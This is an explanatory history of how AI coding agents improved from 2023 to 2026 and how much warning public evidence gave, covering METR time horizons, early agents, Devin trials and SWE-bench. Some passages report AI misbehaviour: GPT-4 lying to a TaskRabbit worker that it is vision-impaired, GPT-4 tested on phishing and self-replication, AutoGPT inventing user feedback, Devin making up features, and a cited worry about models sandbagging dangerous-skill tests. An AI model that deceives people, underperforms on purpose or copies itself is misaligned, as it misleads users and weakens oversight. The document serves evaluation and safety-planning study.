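# Warning signs before AI coding agents became capable, 2023 to 2025

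## Coding agents and the question of warning time

A coding agent is a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) running in a loop with tools such as a command line, a file editor and a test runner, so that it can carry out a software task by itself. In 2023, coding agents only occasionally completed real software tasks, and they often failed when rerun on the same task. By the end of 2025, they were doing work that takes a skilled person hours. Many plans for handling dangerous AI rely on seeing it coming, so it matters for AI safety how far ahead an observer could have predicted this change from public evidence alone.

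In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal" and says a coding agent needs a tool that can execute code. The program around the model is called the scaffold, or the harness in Willison's *How coding agents work*. It gives the model its tools, manages what text the model sees and determines when to stop. According to the workshop notes *Coding agents*, the scaffold sends the model a prompt, checks whether the reply calls for a tool, runs any tool it calls for, feeds the result back and repeats the cycle.

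Suppose a user reports that a calendar library gives the wrong weekday for 29 February. A developer passes this report, called an "issue", to an agent. The agent reads the issue, searches the code for the function that computes weekdays, edits a line and runs the project's tests. Two tests fail because the edit broke a neighbouring function. The error messages go back to the model as text, and the model produces a second edit. The tests pass, and the agent stops and hands over the change.

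Code completion, the older kind of AI help, has no such loop. A programmer types the start of a function, the model suggests the rest, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion, runs the code and fixes whatever breaks. Because a person looks at every line, a completion tool can be useful even if it is often wrong. An agent has to notice and fix its own errors over many steps.

An agent's performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model. Elicitation is the effort testers put into the scaffold, prompts and extra computation to get the best performance out of a model, and it can change a result greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a cybersecurity benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (errors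 that let data spill past the memory allotted to it). With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. The single-try success rate of 71% is closer to what a user would get by handing over a job once without checking or retrying it, while the 100% is closer to what the model can do if somebody picks out the successful run.

In outline, the period went like this:

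- 2023: Agents finish occasional short tasks; SWE-bench, a test built from real software issues, appears in October.
- 2024: The first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, arrive in September.
- 2025: Anthropic releases its coding agent Claude Code early in the year, and by December many developers hand whole projects to agents.
- 2026: The best agents finish test tasks that take a person about a working week.

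### Why lead time matters to safety plans

Lead time is the time between a signal becoming public and the event it pointed to. AI companies' safety policies depend on it. Under the usual scheme, developers test models at intervals for "precursor" abilities, which are weaker or partial versions of a dangerous ability. If the tests find no precursor, the developer keeps building larger models until the next round. If they find one, the developer has a "safety buffer" to put safeguards in place. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discuss this buffer openly, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy rely on it without stating it.

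Barnett and Thiergart think this scheme is poorly supported and describe two ways it could fail. The time between the precursor and the dangerous ability might be shorter than the time between tests. Or both abilities might appear at once because of a common cause, such as a better elicitation method. The overnight jump from 5% to 71% shows that the second possibility is more than theoretical.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explicitly states a related assumption, which it calls approximate continuity. This is the assumption that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. But if AI systems began to speed up research, several years' worth of inputs could arrive in a few months. Progress would then look sudden on the calendar, and people who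 have to write rules or build safeguards could run short of time even though the assumption still held.

Coding lets us check this kind of reasoning against a completed case. Unreliable coding agents came before reliable ones, and researchers, companies and ordinary programmers were all watching. In some respects, warning signs should have been easy to notice. Nobody had a reason to hide the ability, whereas Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills. But rapid progress may have left less time to notice them. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding was the AI companies' top priority, and that they could train models directly on success because a computer can check whether code works. An ability that nobody trains for might arrive more slowly. Coding can't show how much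 warning a different ability would give, but weak warning here would be a bad sign for abilities that fewer people measure.

### Three meanings of "routine multi-hour agentic coding"

A lead time needs an end point, and the phrase "routine multi-hour agentic coding" can mean at least three things:

- (a) an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take an expert several hours;
- (b) working developers delegate to agents by default;
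- (c) agents succeed on most such tasks in real work.

The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the standard evidence on (a). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert needs, and gives the length at which METR predicts each model will succeed 50% of the time. That length was 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added on 19 December 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Two hours barely counts as "several", so December is the better date for (a).

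A 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed third. A stricter standard also greatly changes when agents count as capable. In *tdko's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, tdo (2025) noted that the length of task GPT-5 could complete fell from 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate to 25 minutes at 80%.

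The evidence for (b) is weaker. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 people found agents too unreliable to use for anything, and that over December tens of thousands of programmers began reporting that they could leave significant projects to Claude. *November Inflection* (2026), published on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, dates the change to November, when Opus 4.5 came out, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models. Neither account shows that the typical developer was delegating by default. The winter of 2025–26 is probably the earliest defensible date.

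Under (c), the event had not yet happened at OpenAI by October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of coding agents inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that OpenAI estimated agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated between March and October, so the rise may not be due only to better agents.

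The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The index measures a share of all work, while OpenAI measures success on delegated tasks, so it can't be used to date (c). It still shows how recent heavy delegation was, even inside a leading AI company.

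Agents looked much more capable on METR's test tasks that same autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could now finish tasks that take a human about a working week. On the other measure, agents finished under half of two-to-four-hour tasks, and most of this gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR's are mainly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The experts who supplied the human times were new to each task, as a new hire would be, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic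 check. The November update included some messier work of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in that work useful.

The lead time depends on the definition used. METR first published its trend in task length in March 2025, about nine months before December 2025, which is the date for (a) and the earliest date for (b). If two hours counts as "several", the lead time is five months. Under (c), at OpenAI, it is at least nineteen months, and the event has not yet happened. December 2025 is a sensible default, but (c) is better for readers concerned with agents that need no checking.

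### Rules for a fair look back

A signal counts as a warning only from the day it became public, so what staff inside the companies knew earlier doesn't count. Charts can mislead on this point because they place a result at the model's release date. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but METR's figure for it followed on 19 December, when programmers were already telling each other that agents had become good. (METR says a typical evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.) That measurement was therefore no warning for (b), although a chart places it before the event.

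This history records misses and false alarms as well as the arguments for fast progress that proved correct. A false alarm is a signal that pointed to an event that did not happen on time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant 50% success on eight-hour tasks by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 50% success on tasks of a little over two hours.

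A miss is an event that the signal did not indicate, and it can happen even when the signal is accurate. In tdo's August 2025 thread, one commenter took GPT-5's 25-minute figure as strong evidence against a well-known forecast of accelerating progress, and could not see how any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold that year. The commenter was right on METR's 50% measure, where Opus 4.5 only about doubled GPT-5's figure. Yet within four months many programmers had changed how they worked, and the commenter's correct reading of the number had given no sign of that change.

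Data that researchers reconstructed later must be labelled as such. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR reported that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. The trend starts in 2019, but it wasn't available until March 2025, so observers in 2023 can't be said to have ignored it. Published figures also change. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a statistical mistake in March 2026. An assessment of what an observer could have known in February 2026 should therefore use the original figure.

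The acceleration in that trend was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. In March 2025, the faster pace was a speculative note in METR's report, based on six data points, as the online post *metr time horizons now 10x year* recalls. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought the year's progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, "but not much faster". Looking back from July 2026, Wiblin says task length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months afterwards, which would put the warning about a year and a half before December 2025.

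In her forecasts of 14 January 2026, Cotra still saw "ambiguity" about whether the recent pace really differed from the long-run one. Starting from a time horizon of five hours, doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours after a year, and doubling every four months gives 40. Her median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, nearer the slower projection. By early March she thought that was much too low, because METR had since estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, the slower projection was a little over six hours and the faster one a little under eight, both within the interval.

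## Early coding agents tried on real tasks, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, no one had published a trend in the length of tasks that agents could complete, so observers relied on anecdotes, product demonstrations and a few small tests. Several of these showed an agent finishing a whole piece of work by itself, but it was hard to judge how much that meant.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The first agents to reach a wide public came out within days of each other, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built BabyAGI while trying to automate the work of a start-up founder (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*).

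An AutoGPT user enters a name, a role and some goals for the agent. The program then repeatedly prompts GPT-4 for the next step. Each reply contains a "thought", the reasoning behind it, a plan, some self-criticism and one command, such as searching the web, writing a file or running code. The user can approve commands one at a time or approve the next hundred in advance. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) shows one step from a run whose goal was to build a to-do list website. The plan was to look for a newer version of the web framework Vue, update if there was one, and then start on the site, and the command was a Google search for the version number.

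BabyAGI was simpler. Nakajima's project page, *BabyAGI*, gives its length as 140 lines, 105 of them code. The user supplies an objective and a first task. The model then works on the task at the top of a list and revises the list as it goes. The original version didn't act on its answers, according to Kahn, though other developers soon wrote versions that did.

Within a week, AutoGPT had 44,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. People posted videos of agents finding sales leads and researching products, and several said an agent had written, tested and debugged software without help.

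A Tom's Hardware reviewer tried both programs that April and couldn't find a practical use that either did well. In the best session, the reviewer asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented design company. AutoGPT produced three web pages after 45 minutes and dozens of steps. But the privacy policy said the company might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, even though the reviewer had specified that it collected no user data. In another session, AutoGPT drafted a Windows tutorial and proposed testing it on a group of users. Ten seconds later it returned a barely changed draft, which it said was refined "based on the feedback received", although no users had tested the tutorial.

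When a reviewer asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials, it wrote one, replaced the whole task list and began again at number one, continuing until the reviewer stopped it manually. Xiao cites AutoGPT users who left it running overnight and found it still stuck in a loop. The developer behind the blog Thought Eddies got a soup recipe with a broken link on a third attempt with AutoGPT, and concluded that the agent could do a lot of activities but not accomplish much.

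Every step was a paid call to GPT-4, which Xiao estimated at about 29 cents, or $14.40 for a small task of 50 steps. The estimate is on the high side because it assumes that every step fills the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once).

One experiment from those weeks resembles the coding agents of 2025 more than either program does. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* reproduced an 8 April 2023 post by a user who had built a coding loop inspired by Nakajima's. A person writes the tests, and the agent revises its code until they pass. The tests give the loop something outside the model to check against, which AutoGPT lacked when it made up its user feedback. Gizmodo noted that getting accurate code this way still took a lot of human guidance.

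In November 2023, *GAIA* (2023) put numbers on AutoGPT's performance. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions that call for web browsing, reading files and using tools, each with one short correct answer. It tests general assistants and not only coders. People answered about 92% correctly. The easiest level needs at most about five steps and the middle level roughly five to ten:

| System | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
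|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools picked by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |

The autonomous loop helped a little on easy questions and hurt on longer ones. It took over seven minutes per easy question, while GPT-4 alone took about eleven seconds. The bottom row suggests that the model could already make some use of tools but did much better when a person chose them. The benchmark's makers suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings partly caused its poor results.

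### The autonomy tests of GPT-4

More careful testing had begun before AutoGPT existed. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself to new machines. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

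In preliminary tests, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and didn't have access to the version released to the public, which had a longer context window and solved some problems better.

A short excerpt from the TaskRabbit test drew more attention than ARC had expected. In the excerpt, the model needs someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and tells the worker it has hired that it is a person with a vision impairment. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a fuller account published later, describes the help the model had. The opening prompt included an instruction to hire a human. ARC had no browsing tool yet, so a researcher carried out each click and typed the results back in as text. When the model tried to pass a puzzle to a copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with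 a hint to ask the worker. The last puzzle expired before the model could submit the answer, and the researcher stopped the run.

ARC had deliberately allowed this help, to look for abilities the model was close to having. That was sensible to study, but someone who read only the excerpt couldn't have known about the help. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retold the story more than three years later and added that people had done a good deal of the work.

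In their next study the team stopped rescuing agents that got stuck, and stepped in only to get around a model's refusals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tried four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks. Of the 48 pairings of agent and task, nine ended in success. At least one agent managed each of these four tasks:

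- finding a password in a computer's files
- listing the most-read BBC news stories
- looking up an Austrian vote count on Wikipedia
- placing a phone call through Twilio, a service that lets programs make calls

No agent completed the harder tasks, which included setting up a language model on a rented server and writing a new agent from scratch.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched completed three more tasks than an early version. This is the closest these trials came to measuring improvement, but it compares only two versions of one model on a dozen tasks. The researchers made no forecast, saying that one would require more tasks and repeated measurements over time. They warned that their tests couldn't rule out much more capable agents in the near future.

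*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes an outside programmer's attempt to repeat the results with a home-made GPT-4 agent, working from an earlier version of the report. The programmer reported completing five of the nine tasks attempted, including all four that METR's agents had managed and a Bitcoin wallet that they had failed to set up. The comparison is loose because the programmer could edit the agent's commands before they ran, reworded one task that the model had refused, and skipped three that the agent looked almost certain to fail. Still, the result shows that METR's successes didn't depend on one team's set-up, and that one person's scaffold could add another.

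OpenAI later published its own counts in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The model succeeded in none of 100 trials of self-replication tasks, although it completed some substeps, and in none of ten trials of machine learning tasks from METR. These counts cover every attempt, but a score of zero can't show whether agents are getting closer to success. By March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) had reported successful self-replication with a different set-up.

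### Devin's launch and the independent trials

Cognition, a start-up with $21 million in new funding, announced Devin on 12 March 2024. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions" and correct its own mistakes. Videos showed it building and publishing a website, fixing bugs in open-source projects and doing a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Cognition also reported a benchmark score several times the previous best. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* quoted a further claim that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies, and asked whether the launch was a marketing stunt. Few people could check these claims because Cognition was admitting users from a waiting list.

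A month later, 80 Level reported that the host of a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs had accused Cognition of lying about the Upwork video. According to a summary of his video, Best of AI's *Debunking Devin* (2024), his two main charges were that Devin hadn't delivered what the client asked for, and that the errors it fixed were in its own code, although viewers would think it was repairing code found on the internet. If he was right, the video didn't show what had alarmed programmers, an agent meeting a client's requirements. It still showed an agent writing code and fixing errors in it, which is much of what a coding agent has to do.

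Devin went on general sale in December 2024, nine months after the launch, and customers began to publish results. An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI gave it ten tasks on the company's chat application and described them in *Testing Devin* (2024). The ten tasks cost $212 in total. Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest, which was to write a stand-in database client for tests. It half-succeeded at another, which the engineer took over and finished. The other eight attempts produced either no working change or one that didn't solve the problem, even after rounds of correction.

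In January 2025 the research company Answer.AI published the larger trial, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Its staff tried 20 tasks with Devin and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

Their first task went well. A team member asked Devin to put data from Notion, a note-taking and database service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation for both services, worked out that it needed credentials from Google, and told the user which menus and buttons to click to create them. It then wrote and ran a script, which was wordy but worked, and sent back a link to a correctly formatted sheet. The job took about an hour, including a few minutes of the user's time.

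In a later task, Devin had to add a feature to an existing app. The app stored values from earlier runs in a database, and the feature was meant to compare these with what a user typed in and show a notice when the two differed. One of the staff spent several hours going through Devin's attempts and trying to get the feature to work, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. On another job, Devin spent over a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support, and made up features that would have allowed it. Answer.AI counted that job as inconclusive because the task was impossible.

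The staff couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, but there is a possible one in their appendix's list of tasks. All three successes were among the 11 tasks that involved starting something new or doing research, and none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. With only three successes, this split would occur by chance about one time in seven. Three of the failures also involved nbdev, a specialised tool that Answer.AI uses heavily, so they aren't fully independent. The grading was also generous in places. One research task was graded a success even though the code it produced contained mistakes, which the user was happy to treat as a sketch.

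These cases were familiar to a Stanford researcher who had used Devin for a month. In *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, the researcher contrasted its 3 successes in 20 tasks with the steep rise in benchmark scores, and attributed much of the gap to how people and agents work together. Users change their minds, know things they haven't written down and want to step in partway. Answer.AI's experience fits this explanation, since its staff did better with Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer steers the AI step by step. If so, the trials partly measured how well Devin worked with people, and a better model alone might not have improved that.

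Cognition published a review of its own product, Devin, at the end of 2025. Working developers were already changing their habits by then, so the review couldn't have served as a warning.

### Early signals or selected demonstrations

Here are the trials that counted every attempt, in rough order of date:

| Trial | Attempts | Full successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | 48 | 9 | 19% |
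| *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, 2023 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| *GPT-4o System Card*, 2024 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| *Testing Devin*, December 2024 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, January 2025 | 20 | 3 | 15% |

Agents almost certainly did not get worse between 2023 and the start of 2025, although the last column seems to show that they did. The early successes were small errands like looking up a number, while Devin's customers wanted working features. Because every tester chose different tasks, these figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of improvement.

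There is still a good argument that the successes were an early signal. When Devin connected Notion to Google Sheets, it showed that a 2024 model could do every step of that job. Better models might succeed more often, and on harder tasks, without any new idea. The Tom's Hardware reviewer wrote in April 2023 that agents would improve as the underlying models did. The Liquid AI engineer, even after seeing eight failures, thought that Devin could be a lot better within six months. Both were right that agents would improve, but the reviewer gave no date, and the engineer based the six-month estimate on confidence in Devin's developers, not on a measured trend.

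The opposing argument is that people publish what works. If 10,000 people each try an agent once and it succeeds in one of every 50 attempts, they will have about 200 successes to post. That is as many as 400 people would get from an agent that succeeds half the time, and someone watching the videos can't tell the two agents apart. Answer.AI's trial of Devin shows how easily this happens. Devin succeeded at its first two tasks, so a post written at that point would have reported a perfect record, but it succeeded at only one of the next 18.

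I find the second argument stronger on timing and the first stronger on what was possible. Showing only the successes can hide how often an agent fails, but a working spreadsheet is still evidence that the agent could make one, unless a person quietly did the difficult part, as in the TaskRabbit excerpt.

To separate the two, somebody would have had to fix a set of tasks in advance, ranging from very easy to very hard so that scores didn't stay at zero. They would also have had to count every attempt, log all human help, and rerun the set on each new model with the best scaffold available. The task set would have needed to be much larger than the ones in these trials. With 3 successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Telling a 15% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable confidence takes around 120 tasks in each round.

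Scores on GAIA suggest what such a record might have looked like. AutoGPT's scores in November 2023 work out to just under 5% across all three levels. In October 2025 the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 64.8%. That agent used a different scaffold and was tested on only the 165 public questions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but these differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Rerunning the benchmark every few months would have shown the rise as it happened, and it needn't have cost much. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, scored 64.2% for $122.

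## SWE-bench scores from 2% to above 80%

Unlike the early trials, SWE-bench has a fixed set of tasks that people rerun on each new model. Available since October 2023, it measures whether an AI system can fix real issues from open-source software projects, and each fix is checked by running tests. In just over two years, the best published score on SWE-bench, or on the cleaned-up version that replaced it, rose from about 2% to 80.9%.

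OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for "Medium" risk from autonomous models under its Preparedness Framework, according to the company's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### Building and grading a problem

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject, in 12 popular Python projects. The researchers kept merged requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests and kept only the requests where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. That left 2,294 problems.

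One real issue comes from SymPy, a library for doing algebra. A user passed the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to a function called kernS, which should have turned it into a mathematical expression. The function crashed because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent gets the user's report and a copy of SymPy from just before the human fix, but not the fix itself or the tests. It has to find the function, work out why it crashes and edit the code.

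The grading program then runs a test from the original pull request, which checks that kernS now returns the right fraction. It also runs tests that passed before the edit, in case the agent broke something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. Developers who reviewed this problem for OpenAI thought its test was fair, because any correct fix would pass.

Other problems were less fair. In one from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The project's developers had decided to phase out the setting, and the test checks for a warning message in the exact words they chose in a discussion the agent can't see, so an agent that made the setting work would fail.

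OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove flawed problems from SWE-bench. They had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one. They dropped any problem that at least one of the three flagged as seriously flawed, which removed 68.3% of those screened. In August 2024 they released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the screeners expected 39% to take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes, 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three problems to take more than four hours. An agent could therefore score about 91% without solving any problem expected to take more than an hour. These estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" issues,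 they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though four issues are too few to correct the estimates for the whole set.

### The record scores

| Date | System | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no agent loop | full set | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Devin | random quarter of the full set | 13.86% |
| March 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | full set | 12.47% |
| August 2024 | Best agent on the public leaderboard | full set | 20% |
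| August 2024 | Agentless with GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Verified | 49% |
| December 2024 | o3, announced but not released | Verified | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Verified | 74.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified, 477 problems | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |
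| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 96.0% |

A single line through all these rows would be misleading, mainly because the test changed in August 2024. The same model and scaffold, GPT-4o with Agentless, scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase came from Verified having fewer long tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected from removing impossible problems.

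Smaller differences affect other rows. Devin was tested on a sample of about 570 problems, so its score has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, which is too wide to rank it above SWE-agent. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 of the others, its score would have been 71.5%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such exclusions as fairly common and their effect as probably small, but they are reason enough to ignore the 0.4-point difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

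Sources report two scores for Claude Opus 4.6. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which collects Anthropic's published results, lists 81.42%, an average of 25 trials with a modified prompt. *SWE-bench*, a page of online notes on Anthropic's models, gives 80.8% in the standard set-up.

### Gains from scaffolds and gains from models

Claude 2 set the first record, 1.96%, without working as an agent. A keyword search picked out files that seemed related to the issue, and the model had to write a fix from those files in one attempt, without running any code. The search found at least one of the files that needed changing in only about 35% of cases. Only 43% of Claude 2's patches (files listing the lines to change) could be applied to the code. Even when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the issues, so poor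 search was not the only problem.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on the full SWE-bench set from 1.31% with keyword search to 12.47%, without changing the model. It ran the model in a loop with commands designed for language models. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. The search command returns a request for a narrower query if it finds more than 50 matches. The edit command checks the syntax of each change, discards invalid ones and shows the model the error.

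On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 problems, they tested several set-ups with the same model:

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Score on Lite |
|---|---|
| Keyword search, no loop | 2.67% |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 7.33% |
| The same, plus a worked example in the prompt | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% |

The loop accounts for part of the gain, and the special commands for much of the rest. Without the edit command, SWE-agent's score fell to 10.3%. By August 2024, CodeR, a scaffold from other developers, had raised GPT-4's score on Lite to 28.3%, according to OpenAI. Changing the model raised scores much less in that first year. With keyword search on the full set, replacing Claude 2 with the newer Claude 3 Opus raised the score from 1.97% to 3.79%.

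By late 2024, most of the gains came from better models. Anthropic got 49% from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately minimal scaffold of a prompt, a command line and a file editor. Its staff noticed that the model corrected itself more often than older models did, and tried several solutions where they had kept repeating a mistake. In July 2025, the SWE-bench team reported 65% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent in September 2026. The scaffold's developers may have improved it in between, but it is too small to account for most of the 32-point rise.

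Scaffolds still affected some models' scores in 2025. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own test with Agentless. The strongest models seem to depend less on the scaffold. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists February 2026 results for models that were each run in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79%, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 68.4% to 76%.

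### Reading the curve at the time

At the end of 2023, only a few models had SWE-bench scores, all under 2%, and there were no earlier scores from which to estimate a rate of progress. It was more informative that Jimenez and colleagues described their methods as the simplest baselines and encouraged others to try agents. SWE-agent later set its record with a version of GPT-4 Turbo dated November 2023. A model available that winter could therefore solve an eighth of the problems with the right scaffold, about six times the 1.96% recorded in 2023.

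Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% in August 2024 to 49% in October and 71.7% in December. A straight line through the August and December scores reaches 100% in March 2025, but the best scores were still around 75% in August 2025.

The kinds of problems in the test were a better guide to what agents would soon be able to do than how fast scores were rising. At the end of 2024, it was reasonable to expect that agents would soon handle most short, clearly described bug fixes in well-known Python projects. The scores were weak evidence about work lasting several hours, because only 45 of the 500 problems were expected to take more than an hour. They also didn't match the results that Devin's customers published in the same weeks, which showed that most of their trials had failed.

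How fast scores seemed to be rising in mid-2025 depended on whether an observer counted o3's score, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but didn't release the model until April 2025. With the announcement included, the record had barely moved in five months, from 71.7% to 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in May, which suggests a plateau. Among models that people could use, the best score had risen from 49% in October to 62.3% in February (or 70.2% with the custom scaffold) and then to 72.7% in May, which suggests steady and rapid progress.

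That June, Brand and Denain gave a cautious assessment that has held up well. They thought saturation, when scores stop rising because few valid unsolved problems remain, would be strong evidence that models could fix small to medium issues in Python projects by themselves, leaving engineers to work on system design and new features. But they doubted that the scores would carry over to the private code most engineers work on, which models haven't seen. Nearly half the problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

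### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

In March 2026 METR tested whether a score of 60% means that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues. It recruited four active maintainers, who decide what gets merged into their projects. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one was from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

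Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. Maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of the 27 problems involved, so METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore whether a patch included tests. This helped the agents, which hadn't been told to write tests.

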